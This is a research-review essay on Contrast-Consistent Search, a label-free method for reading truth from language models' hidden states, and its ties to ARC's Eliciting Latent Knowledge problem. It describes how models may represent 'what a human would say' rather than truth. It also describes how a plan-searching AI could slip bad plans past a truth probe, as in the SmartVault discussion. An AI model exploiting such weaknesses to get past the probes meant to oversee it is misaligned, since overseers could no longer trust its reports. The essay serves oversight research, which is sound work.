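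When CCS works, it splits each pair of texts between two groups, one true and one false. The loss doesn't determine which group contains the true texts. According to *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), that depends on the random weights at the start of training.

A probe and its reversed version don't always have exactly the same loss. Reversing the scores (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.8), which lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. This difference comes from the asymmetric confidence loss, which is lower for the pair whose scores add up to less than 1, whichever answer is right. With the correction by Farquhar and colleagues, both versions have a loss of 0.02.

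No adjustment of this kind could identify which end of the direction represents truth, because the rule behind the loss is symmetric between truth and falsehood. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and they still would if every truth value were flipped.

In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which group to call true. They calculated the accuracy for both ways of naming the groups and reported the higher one, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation". It uses a single yes-or-no fact from the labels, which a few questions with known answers would normally be enough to supply.

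In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also propose a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups. If it has sorted them correctly, one is true and the other false, so "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, and the same statement with "or" must be true. The group that the "and" statement falls into is therefore the false one. This works because "and", unlike negation, does not treat truth and falsehood alike.

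The proposal assumes that the model can evaluate compound statements and that the probe's direction still applies to them. *CCS on compound sentences* gives some evidence on this from TruthfulQA answers and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Probes trained on single answers were about 75% accurate at judging whether two answers were both correct, about the same as on single answers. With "or", their accuracy was only 61% to 64%. Supervised probes reached about 97% on both the "and" and "or" tasks, so the models did contain the information. The post suggests that the probes did badly on "or" because it can mean "one or both" or "one but not both". That ambiguity would not affect the proposal, since "or" is true in both senses when exactly one of the two statements is true.

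An accuracy of 75% could be enough, because one could test many compound statements and go with the majority. The experiment did not test whether the groups can be named this way. The right answer to every "and" question of this kind is "no", and subtracting the averages of a set whose answers are all the same removes the signal. The averages would therefore have to come from a more balanced set of questions. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang report in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* that they used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised.

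### Clustering the differences

Since the answer depends only on the difference between a pair's hidden states, one can also look for structure in these differences directly, which Burns and colleagues call contrastive representation clustering. In the cat example, the difference is (0, 2) for the question whose answer is "yes" and (0, −2) for the one whose answer is "no". If the two halves of a pair differ mainly in truth, the differences for many questions should form two clusters on opposite sides of zero.

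The simpler of two variants uses the top principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. It projects every difference onto this direction and puts those below zero in one cluster and the rest in the other. Standard linear algebra gives the direction exactly, so this variant doesn't need to minimise a loss by trial and error.

Burns and colleagues saw a drawback in relying on variance. A network could represent something with large numbers in one layer and shrink them in the next, and its behaviour would be the same as if the numbers had been small throughout. Their other variant, bimodal salience search, looks instead for a direction along which the differences form two humps. It minimises this ratio:

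(variance of the values below zero + variance of the values at or above zero) / variance of all the values

Suppose four differences have the values −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along one direction and −3, −1, 1 and 3 along another. The overall variance is about 4 along the first direction and 5 along the second, so the principal-component method would choose the second. Bimodal salience search would choose the first, which has two tight clusters, because the ratio of the two clusters' summed variances to the overall variance is about 0.005 there and 0.4 along the second. Multiplying all the values by ten would leave both ratios unchanged. Like CCS, bimodal salience search needs repeated attempts from random starting points to find the best direction, and neither variant determines which cluster is the true one.

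Neither variant mentions probabilities or negation in what it optimises, but the principal-component method is closer to CCS than it looks. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why. Let *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ be the weighted sums for the two halves of a pair. Both average zero once the averages have been subtracted, so the variance of their difference is

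average of (*s*⁺)² + average of (*s*⁻)² − 2 × average of *s*⁺*s*⁻.

The first two terms are large when the sums are far from zero, which the confidence loss encourages. The last term adds to the variance when *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ have opposite signs, which the consistency loss encourages. Maximising the variance therefore rewards roughly the same things as CCS.

But choosing the direction with the largest variance in the difference can favor large values over opposite signs. Suppose one direction gives two pairs the sums (6, 1) and (−6, −1), and another gives them (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The variance of the difference is 25 for the first direction and 16 for the second, so the first is chosen, even though it puts both halves of each pair on the same side of zero. CCS would give that direction a high consistency loss.

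Schouten and Bloem's method avoids this by keeping only the last of the three terms. It picks the direction for which the product *s*⁺*s*⁻ is most negative on average, so it would choose the second direction, where the product is −4 rather than 6. Like the principal-component method, it has an exact solution and needs no random starting weights. The two methods gave similar results on most of the nine datasets when Schouten and Bloem took hidden states from the token that gives the answer. When they used hidden states from the full stop after it, the top principal component did little better than guessing on three datasets, with accuracies of 51% to 56%, while their method reached 93% to 99%. On those three datasets, the direction that separated true from false was only the second or fourth largest source of variation in the differences.

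## What did the 2022 experiments show, and what explains the accuracy?

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. In four of the datasets, the task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, or which of two topics a text is about. The other six test reading, everyday reasoning and general knowledge. For example, the task in COPA is to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options, and BoolQ consists of yes-no questions. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA), trained on 60% of them and tested on the other 40%. They also worded each task in about nine ways and averaged the results, because a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the wording.

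The main baseline was the zero-shot answer. Some models favour one answer almost regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. The last column below gives results for a probe trained with labels on the same hidden states.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
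|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, which inflates its zero-shot accuracy. This is a good reason to exclude it, but with T0 included, CCS's lead over calibrated zero-shot would be about 1 percentage point instead of 4.

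CCS closes about 40% of the gap between plain zero-shot and the labelled probe, and about 24% of the gap when zero-shot is calibrated. The second figure is fairer because calibration relies on the right answers being evenly split, and CCS relies on much the same thing when it subtracts the averages.

Most of the 4-point lead comes from T5, on which CCS gained almost 13 points. Across the other four models the average gain was just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the baseline. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, so random variation in the test questions doesn't explain the lead. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of models, which seems to matter much more.

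The baseline could probably be stronger too. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 3.2 for CCS, so a well-chosen wording might make up the 4 points by itself, although it might also help CCS. And a method that gets 29% of two-way questions wrong is too unreliable for judging whether a powerful system is safe. Burns and colleagues say they mainly wanted to know whether questions could be answered from hidden states without labels, rather than to beat zero-shot, and 71% is an interesting result for that purpose.

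### More than the model's output?

A probe might learn something specific to one dataset, such as which of two labels tends to be correct. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Most transferred well. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger repeated some of the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90%. A single CCS probe trained on all of these datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each.

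CCS therefore seems to find something the tasks have in common. It need not be truth, since "what an educated person would say" would transfer between these datasets equally well.

Another worry is that CCS only recovers what the model would have answered anyway. If so, it should work best on the last layer, which is closest to the output. In T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues got better results from the middle layers.

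Roger found a related effect in GPT-J by adding words after the proposed answer. With "That's right!" at the end, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer but lost less accuracy eight layers earlier. Roger's tentative explanation is that GPT-J's last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next word, which after a distracting phrase may have little to do with whether the earlier statement was true. This can't fully explain the drop, because a labelled probe on the last layer did as well as before, so the information was still there and CCS failed to find it.

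The most direct test used prompts meant to mislead the model. Burns and colleagues put a list of questions with absurd answers before the real question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the errors in its output while still representing the right answer internally. In UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

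This looks like a model saying one thing and knowing another, but there are several reasons to doubt that reading:

- UnifiedQA was the only model that the prefix badly affected. In the other five, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 points or rose. In DeBERTa it fell by 0.8 points and CCS fell by 3.1.
- The result depends on where one looks. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. With hidden states from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as zero-shot did.
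- In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects. The prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the text the model was used to, and not because the model was copying its mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also looked at which words UnifiedQA gave the highest probability when classifying film reviews. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative", but with it they were unrelated to the review, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. The prefix could just as easily have confused the model, though, and staying accurate on confusing text would make a probe useful but wouldn't show that it can detect lies.

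A less prominent experiment is better evidence that CCS can be more accurate than a model's output. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa a sentence describing a review as positive or negative, followed by the review itself, and took the hidden state at the very end. DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words, and this text had none, so there was no particular reason for its output at that point to indicate whether the description was right. The best accuracy they could get from the output was 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%, so the information was plainly in the hidden state. But nothing was pushing the model toward a false answer, so the experiment tests CCS against an output that carries little information, not a misleading one.

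### The pairs or the loss?

The consistency and confidence losses get most of the attention because they express a logical property of truth. One can test how much they contribute to the accuracy by keeping the contrast pairs and the mean subtraction but replacing the losses with another search method.

Burns and colleagues had already done this with their two clustering methods. In their main comparison, taking the top principal component of the differences averaged 69.2% accuracy and bimodal salience search averaged 69.8%, against 71.2% for CCS. Another table in the paper, apparently from different runs, gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the two methods. So a standard technique with no explicit negation constraint reaches 97% or 98% of CCS's accuracy.

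That percentage slightly overstates how well the clustering methods do, since guessing would score 70% on the same measure. They keep between half and three quarters of CCS's 4-point gain over calibrated zero-shot. Even so, most of CCS's performance can be achieved without training on its loss function. When the two halves of a pair differ in little except which is true, the largest difference between their hidden states will often be the one between true and false.

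Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that representations of truth are "salient" and so fairly easy to find. CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. For that experiment they used the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, which can't be identified without labels.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, compared more ways of searching, on five of the datasets and hidden states from smaller models. On average the top principal component slightly beat CCS. They concluded that the contrast pairs drive the method's success and that the exact formula for the loss is not essential. The averages conceal some enormous differences, however:

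| Hidden states and dataset | CCS | Top principal component | Random probes | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 97.8% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 98.5% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 52.3% | 78.0% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| UnifiedQA decoder, Amazon | 94.0% | 76.8% | 63.6% | 94.3% |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 50.0% | 82.5% | 65.5% | 94.3% |
| Average of all 20 combinations | 71.1% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 86.7% |

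The choice of loss clearly affects accuracy in particular cases, sometimes by 30 points, but these results don't show that a loss based on the logic of truth finds truth more reliably than one based on variance. The two losses also overlap, because the variance of the differences already rewards scores that are large and opposite. The results suggest that the particular consistency formula adds little on average, though consistency itself may still play a part.

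If CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs, then flawed pairs should cause failures, and COPA seems to be an example. CCS averaged 59% on COPA in experiments by Schouten and Bloem, who looked at which answers scored highest and lowest along the top direction their own method found. One question describes a host serving dinner and offers two outcomes, that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The answers differ in pleasantness as well as truth, and the top direction mostly tracked pleasantness. It was no better than guessing at picking the right answer. The second direction got 70%, so the model did represent something closer to what the researchers were after, but the pairs had failed to isolate it.

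### How well do random directions do?

The random probes in the table average a surprising 64% accuracy, even though their weights are drawn at random and never trained. Roger found that such probes average about 75% on some of the easier datasets.

Part of the explanation is that the test labels are used to choose which end of a direction means "true". Without this step, random probes would average exactly 50%, because every list of weights is as likely as the same list with its signs flipped, which gives the opposite answers.

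Choosing the better sign can't produce such numbers by itself. If a probe's answers were independent coin flips, choosing the better sign on 400 test questions would raise its expected accuracy only to about 52%. Random directions can reach 75% only if they usually line up fairly well with the feature being tested, with either sign. That happens when the feature accounts for a large share of the differences between the two halves of a pair.

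This result counts both for and against the 2022 work. A co-author of the 2022 paper, replying to Roger, welcomed it as further evidence that accurate directions are salient, and pointed out that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. The co-author doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, but agreed that they were a better baseline than 50%. CCS looks much less impressive against that baseline in the experiments of Fry and colleagues, where it beat random probes by 7 points, about a third of the gap between random probes and a labelled probe. On GPT-Neo, a model trained only to predict the next word, CCS averaged 55.1% and random probes 56.0%, while a labelled probe reached 75.8%.

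Choosing the sign on the test data helps CCS most when a probe is barely working. It hardly matters for a highly accurate probe, because a handful of labelled questions would have settled the sign anyway. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority of eleven labelled questions would give the correct sign about 93% of the time. If it is right 55% of the time, it would take about 270 questions to be 95% sure of the sign. Choosing the sign this way also means that no probe can score below 50%. Zero-shot answers get no such help, because the model's output already specifies an answer.

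Burns and colleagues describe choosing whether a high probe score means "true" or "false" separately for each test set, which also weakens the evidence from transfer. A probe whose high scores meant "true" on film reviews and "false" on BoolQ would be rated accurate on both, even though nobody could use it on a new dataset without first finding out what a high score meant there.

Later work has set the sign in different ways. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in the output of language models, includes CCS as a baseline and sets the sign using labels from the training data rather than the test data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) keeps the 2022 convention and reports results from the best layer for each dataset. Although both choices favour CCS, it reached only 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca (replies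 from an assistant). The paper's new label-free method reached 77%, 91% and 68%.

### Twenty probes for one feature

Burns had suggested that a language model would represent only a few truth-like features, so picking out the model's own beliefs would take little extra information. Roger tested this by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that no probe could reuse them. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy had fallen only slightly by the twentieth.

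Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that the one corresponding to the model's beliefs might be hard to find. Combinations of the 20 directions often work well too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are about a million candidates.

The author who replied to Roger had a good objection to this. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, (1, 1) for every true text and (−1, −1) for every false one. Either number alone sorts the texts perfectly. The corresponding directions are at right angles, but they express a single feature that the model has stored twice. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so they have room for many more copies.

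In another experiment that supports this, Roger averaged the hidden states of the true texts and of the false texts, and removed the direction running from one average to the other. Afterwards neither CCS nor a probe trained with labels could do better than guessing. In the example with two numbers, this would be the direction (1, 1), and removing it would leave every text at (0, 0). CCS had found directions that were good enough to classify with, but not the one that carried all the information a linear probe could use. Removing a CCS direction is therefore a poor way to test what a model does without the feature.

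Roger measured only the accuracy of the 20 probes, but what matters for eliciting knowledge is whether they would give different answers. Two probes that are each at least 91% accurate on the same questions must agree on at least 82% of them, so they can't differ much on questions like these. They could still disagree on questions where common opinion differs from the truth, and the datasets contain few of those by design.

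### Confident and inconsistent

Roger found that CCS probes often have a higher loss on unseen questions than one might expect from a truth-like probe. On the test set, they sometimes did worse than a probe that gives every text a score of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2. Burns and colleagues had illustrated their method with a chart in which nearly all the answers were confidently "yes" or "no", but it showed training data. On test data, Roger saw many averages near 0.5, because the probe often rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false.

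A probe can still answer correctly when its scores are inconsistent. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are 0.99 and 0.90, the probe has rated two contradictory statements as almost certainly true, and the loss is 1.6. But the average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.90 is 0.545, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores is higher. Roger attributes the inconsistency to overfitting, meaning that the probe has adapted to accidents of the training pairs, and recommends more data or a stronger penalty on large weights. The author who replied thought accuracy much more important than loss. The same author considered the difference between training and test data secondary, because the method needs no labels and one can always add the questions of interest to the training set.

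That is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way of sorting statements into two groups, but it means no longer treating the scores as the model's degrees of belief. Fry and colleagues recommend dropping that interpretation altogether. On BoolQ, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave more confident scores than the probe on its decoder, but it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

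### Limits of the test questions

The datasets helped CCS somewhat because each of the two possible answers was right about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports a considerable loss of accuracy on IMDB film reviews once the split reaches 20 to 80, and on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, at 10 to 90. Splits this uneven would be normal for the questions that matter most in safety. If an AI proposes a thousand plans and people ask whether each one would be catastrophic, they would hope the right answer is "no" for nearly all of them.

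A larger limitation is that accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, not with what the model knows. If a probe gets a question wrong, the model may have been mistaken, or the probe may have missed what the model knew. If the probe is right, it may be detecting the model's prediction of what people would say. The 2022 datasets can't separate these cases because people could supply all the answers.

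Burns and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the work a proof of concept and listing reliability, calibration and the remaining gap to labelled probes as areas to improve. They did not test CCS on a model that was trying to deceive anyone, because they knew of no suitable test. They proposed lie detection as a good stress test for later work, and thought CCS might need changes to ensure it recovered the truth rather than what the model says.

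## How were the academic work and ARC's agenda connected?

ARC released the ELK report in December 2021, almost a year before the CCS paper. It was ARC's first technical report, on a problem ARC believed to be "central to alignment", and ARC ran the prize contest in January and February 2022. The CCS paper appeared online on 7 December 2022, and Burns and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference.

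The ELK report was published first, so it could have influenced the work on CCS, but the Berkeley researchers may have started long before they published, and no public account gives a starting date. Burns was a second-year PhD student in January 2023, so if CCS was doctoral work, it probably began no earlier than autumn 2021. The published experiments also adapt prompts written for T0, a model released in October 2021. So the project could have begun shortly before the ELK report or many months after it.

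### Signs of contact

Burns and colleagues cite the ELK report, though only in their discussion of related work. They write that ELK, like their own problem, is about eliciting knowledge that people cannot evaluate. But they describe ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, and their own as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with current models.

In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who then led ARC's work on evaluating AI models, for discussions of the "longer-term impacts" of the research, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early in the project. This suggests that the early practical help came from outside ARC, and that the conversations with ARC were about what the work might eventually be good for.

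ELK is more prominent in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), which Burns published about a week after the paper. He introduces ELK while stating the problem his work addresses, calls the two problems similar in many ways, and says he is more or less happy with ELK's definition of honesty. He thanks Barnes and Christiano again. In a footnote, he credits Barnes with the idea of distinguishing a model's own beliefs from "what a human would say" by looking at questions too hard for people. This is the only specific proposal in either text that Burns attributes to someone at ARC, and it applies after CCS has found candidate features.

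Both titles contain the phrase "latent knowledge", which is weaker evidence of a connection. Burns and colleagues may well have taken the phrase from ARC, but "latent" is also the usual machine learning word for anything a model represents without displaying it.

### How the method took shape

Replying to a reader of the post, Burns described how he arrived at CCS. He thought about the problem for a while before running any experiments and became fairly sure that something like it should be possible. The first experiments showed "no signs of life", because several details had to be right before any signal appeared. The first version that sometimes worked used principal components, and with more effort it became the simpler of the two clustering methods in the paper.

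He then noticed that a good direction was often the second principal component rather than the first. It also seemed odd to care so much about variance. These two observations led to bimodal salience search. He started to think of clustering as a way to find a direction that satisfies consistency properties only later, and another round of experiments then produced CCS.

According to Burns, the idea of consistency came last, as a new interpretation of a clustering method that already worked. This would help explain why clustering does nearly as well as CCS on the 2022 datasets. It would also mean that CCS did not originate in the consistency checks that the ELK report discusses at length, even though it looks like one of them turned into a training loss. But this account is an inventor's recollection in a forum comment, and it begins with the problem already chosen, so it doesn't show whether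 the ELK report influenced that choice.

The clustering stage has a clear precedent in ordinary machine learning. When a reader suggested that "contrastive" would describe the method better than "unsupervised", Burns replied that it was both, and cited a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words, as an earlier contrastive technique. They took pairs such as "she" and "he" and used principal components to find the direction along which the pairs differed most, which they treated as a direction for gender. Doing the same with pairs of texts that end in "yes" and "no" is close to the first working version of Burns's method.

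Using consistency as a signal also had precedents. Burns and colleagues cite two 2022 papers as the closest earlier methods, one by Jung and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues. Both used agreement among a model's answers to improve those answers without labels. Burns and colleagues object that these methods start from what the model says, and a model trained to imitate people may say false things consistently.

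### What both groups had read in 2021

Several researchers were working on honest AI before ARC published its report. Burns and colleagues open the CCS paper with the risk that language models output falsehoods, and cite three works from 2021: *Truthful AI* by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, *Alignment of Language Agents* by Kenton and colleagues, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the CCS paper and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

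Burns and colleagues attribute to Kenton and colleagues the worry that human raters will reward convincing errors, although the same worry is behind the ELK problem. Burns and colleagues could have taken their whole motivation from papers that predate the ELK report.

Christiano was also part of this earlier discussion. The title of his May 2021 post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, already contains the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator. The CCS paper also cites work Christiano had co-authored by 2018 on training models from human preferences and on amplification and debate, two schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

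Burns was partly reacting against the older work on amplification and debate. He thought these approaches had a reasonable chance of succeeding but took up too much of the field's attention, and he wanted more people to work out new approaches from first principles. So Christiano's influence on the Berkeley project probably goes back further than ELK, and some of it came from Burns disagreeing with him.

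### One problem, two standards

Burns worried that much theoretical work on alignment was ungrounded or intractable, and that much empirical work would stop applying once models surpassed people. Unsupervised methods seemed to avoid both problems. A method that uses no human judgement has no obvious reason to fail when questions become too hard for people to judge, so success on easy questions is some evidence that it will work on hard ones.

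Under ARC's rules, a single coherent counterexample defeats a proposal. Burns, however, suspected that a solution might have to rely on convenient facts about how neural networks happen to turn out, such as their tendency to represent features as directions. He thought real networks were much better behaved than the worst case.

A reader of the post was unhappy about relying on such facts, because a method that depends on them will probably fail when it is optimised against. An error rate that is excellent in a test of knowledge can still make a probe useless for selecting plans. In the SmartVault example, suppose a probe wrongly passes one bad plan in a thousand. It will almost certainly catch any single bad plan. But if the AI searches through a million plans, of which ten thousand are bad, about ten bad plans will pass. If any of them looks better on camera than the good plans do, the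 search will choose it.

Burns agreed that the method in its current form would not withstand this, but answered that the easier problem contained much of the difficulty of the full one. He added that a superhuman model whose answers people could believe would be very useful even if nobody trained against the probe. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it leaves out ARC's most important use for the reporter, which was to veto plans found by a powerful search.

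A second difference is the kind of model each method reads. ARC's predictor outputs camera footage and need not handle language, so the reporter has to learn how the predictor's concepts correspond to English questions. CCS gives a language model a sentence and reads its hidden state, so the model must already have connected the sentence to whatever it knows.

One of Burns's worries about future language models was that they might contain knowledge they don't use when processing a given sentence. He compared them to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go and chess far better than people, but whose concepts, whatever they are, aren't connected to words. This problem is close to the ontology mismatch that ARC concentrated on. CCS doesn't address it, since the method works where training on human text has already connected the model's concepts to words.

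### Where the human simulator comes from

Both groups worried about the same wrong answer, though it would have different causes in each case. ARC's human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence, and Burns warns that CCS might find a feature for "what a human would say".

In the ELK problem, training on human labels might produce a human simulator. An unsupervised method avoids this particular danger because it uses no labels, which is much of its appeal. But a language model is trained to predict human text, so it probably represents what people would say, and CCS could find that feature even without labels.

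Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might represent *only* what a human would say is true, with no separate feature for what the model itself believes. If so, experiments on those models could not have tested whether CCS finds one rather than the other. He says the paper leaves this problem aside.

Despite these differences, both groups assume that the model has something like a belief about the answer, separate from its picture of human opinion. In ARC's game this is practically a rule, since a counterexample counts only if the model knows the right answer, and ARC has no problem to solve where it doesn't. CCS has no equivalent safeguard. It returns whichever direction has the lowest loss, even if the model has no beliefs about the questions. Burns did not think his results showed that existing models had beliefs "in a very meaningful sense", though he expected later ones to.

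### Labels or simplicity?

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches is an exchange in the comments on Burns's post. Burns was evidently replying to an ELK researcher, because he refers to "your current thinking on ELK".

In the post, Burns had suggested that people in alignment neglected unsupervised methods because making a model honest without supervision sounded impossible, and that the paper proved this intuition basically wrong. The ELK researcher thought this was the wrong explanation for the neglect. Unsupervised methods work if the model represents truth in a simple enough way, and on that assumption supervised methods with a penalty on complexity should work too. For instance, if truth is a single direction, reading it off takes one weighted sum, while almost any way of cheating takes far more computation. A supervised probe that prefers simple solutions would then find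 the honest answer without a consistency requirement. On this view, how simply models represent truth matters more than whether the method uses labels.

This is a strong argument, but it is weaker for language models than for ARC's vault. It assumes that working out what a person would say is complicated, which is true in the vault because the reporter has to do that reasoning from the footage. A language model may have already done the reasoning and stored the result as a separate direction. Reading off that result would then also take one weighted sum, and simplicity would give no reason to expect the honest answer. Burns suspected this was true of current models. He said that small neural networks had worked about as well as linear probes in preliminary tests, though less reliably, and guessed that the linear probes did so well because "truth of what a human would say" is roughly linear.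 The ELK researcher had a related reservation, that the gap between human-level and superhuman models may matter more for language models than for other systems, because language models learn from text written by people.

The two also disagreed about how to use labels. The ELK researcher saw no reason to leave them out of training, since adding any available labels could only make the method more likely to work. On this view, an unsupervised method is mainly a form of validation. If a probe performs well only when trained with labels, one should suspect that it has overfitted to them. Burns accepted much of this but had the more ambitious aim of listing enough properties of truth that only truth would have them all, and he did not think human judgement would help much with that. The researcher also suggested training on labels and using consistency as the check. Burns didn't see what this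 would add, since he would have learned little from finding that a supervised probe was consistent.

### Betting on future models

Burns argued that a much stronger model would represent truth even on questions that no person can answer. Given a prompt of very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, a good enough predictor that has the knowledge to answer them should continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly. To do this it has to detect that the text so far is true, just as a model predicting a film review has to detect whether the reviewer liked the film. So the truth of a text should become one of the features the model represents.

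The ELK researcher accepted the first step, and the second if "represent" means only that the information is somewhere in the model. Burns's argument doesn't establish that the information would be easy to read. The comparison that matters is between the instructions "report the truth" and "use what you know to give whatever answer minimises the loss", and the argument gives no reason to think the first is simpler.

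Their forecasts were not far apart. The ELK researcher thought honesty would more likely than not be the simpler policy, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave his own hypothesis a 75% to 80% chance, and guessed that the ELK researcher might say 60%. Most of his figure depended on developers being able to change how they prompted or trained a model if it didn't represent truth conveniently by default.

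The ELK researcher added that all the approaches under discussion would fail only if events took a turn that "just seems kind of crazy", and described the focus on such failures as a "subtle methodological decision". The researcher was therefore working on the worst case without expecting it to happen. This suggests that the contrast between the two framings is less a disagreement about neural networks than it appears, and largely one about which research is worth doing while nobody knows whether the worst case will occur.

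Burns and the ELK researcher also read the 2022 results differently. The researcher was not surprised that CCS could match zero-shot answers, because a model would naturally have a clear internal feature close to whatever it is about to output. Only the margin by which CCS beat those answers would count as evidence. The researcher credited CCS with closing about half the gap between zero-shot answers and a labelled probe, but the share is nearer a quarter when the zero-shot answers are calibrated. It was also unclear what closing the whole gap would have meant, because labels teach a probe what the task is as well. Burns replied that he too would have expected such a feature to exist, but would have expected to need labels to find it.

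### How the paper spread

The paper was immediately popular with alignment researchers. By 25 January 2023, seven weeks after it came out, someone had posted a list of possible extensions. A reader who reviewed the work at length beneath Burns's post around January 2024 recalled that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" When the critique by Farquhar and colleagues was posted on LessWrong, the forum where Burns had posted, the person who chose it for the front page said they knew dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction.

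The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and took its success as a lesson in trying the simplest thing. By the time of the review, though, other researchers had examined the method closely, and the reviewer thought plain CCS did not look like a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. The reviewer also considered the paper's results somewhat overstated and Burns's post much more careful. The reviewer described the whole project as a version of "empirical, average-case" ELK, a label that Burns and colleagues had not used but that fits their own comparison.

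The review also contains a little evidence about whether the paper originated the idea of unsupervised knowledge discovery. The reviewer's draft credited the paper with introducing the idea, but several readers objected. The reviewer then credited the paper with bringing the idea to a wider audience, while noting that it did introduce the idea to many academics.

One reader of the review attributed the excitement to people dramatically overrating the results, partly because they misunderstood what the experiment did and why it worked. That is plausible, since another reader, who liked the post, needed the paper's appendix and a friend's help to understand what it meant to answer a question both "yes" and "no".

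A third reader offered three reasons for the paper's popularity: ELK was then new and exciting, interpretability was arguably the leading direction in alignment research, and CCS gave truth a clear mathematical form, which people wanted to see work. The first reason is speculation, and the ELK report was already a year old, but it is plausible. ARC's contest had led many people to think hard about ELK by late 2022, and CCS gave them an experiment that needed only a small probe and an open model.

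One reply to the second reason was that the work was not really interpretability, because training a probe does not help anyone understand the model better. Burns and colleagues had listed interpretability, honesty and truthfulness among their conference keywords, but not ELK. Discussion on LessWrong tied the work more closely to ELK than the paper had. One user tagged an interview with Burns "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" because no other tag seemed to fit, but was unsure whether Christiano had meant the term so broadly.

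### Later work

Burns moved to OpenAI, where he was the lead author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. He and his co-authors trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The strong models were generally more accurate than their supervisors, but fell well short of what correct labels would have achieved. The experiment is closer to ARC's original problem than CCS is, because it measures how far a model trained on faulty labels reproduces their faults, as a human simulator would. Like ELK research, it also uses imperfect labels, whereas CCS does without labels.

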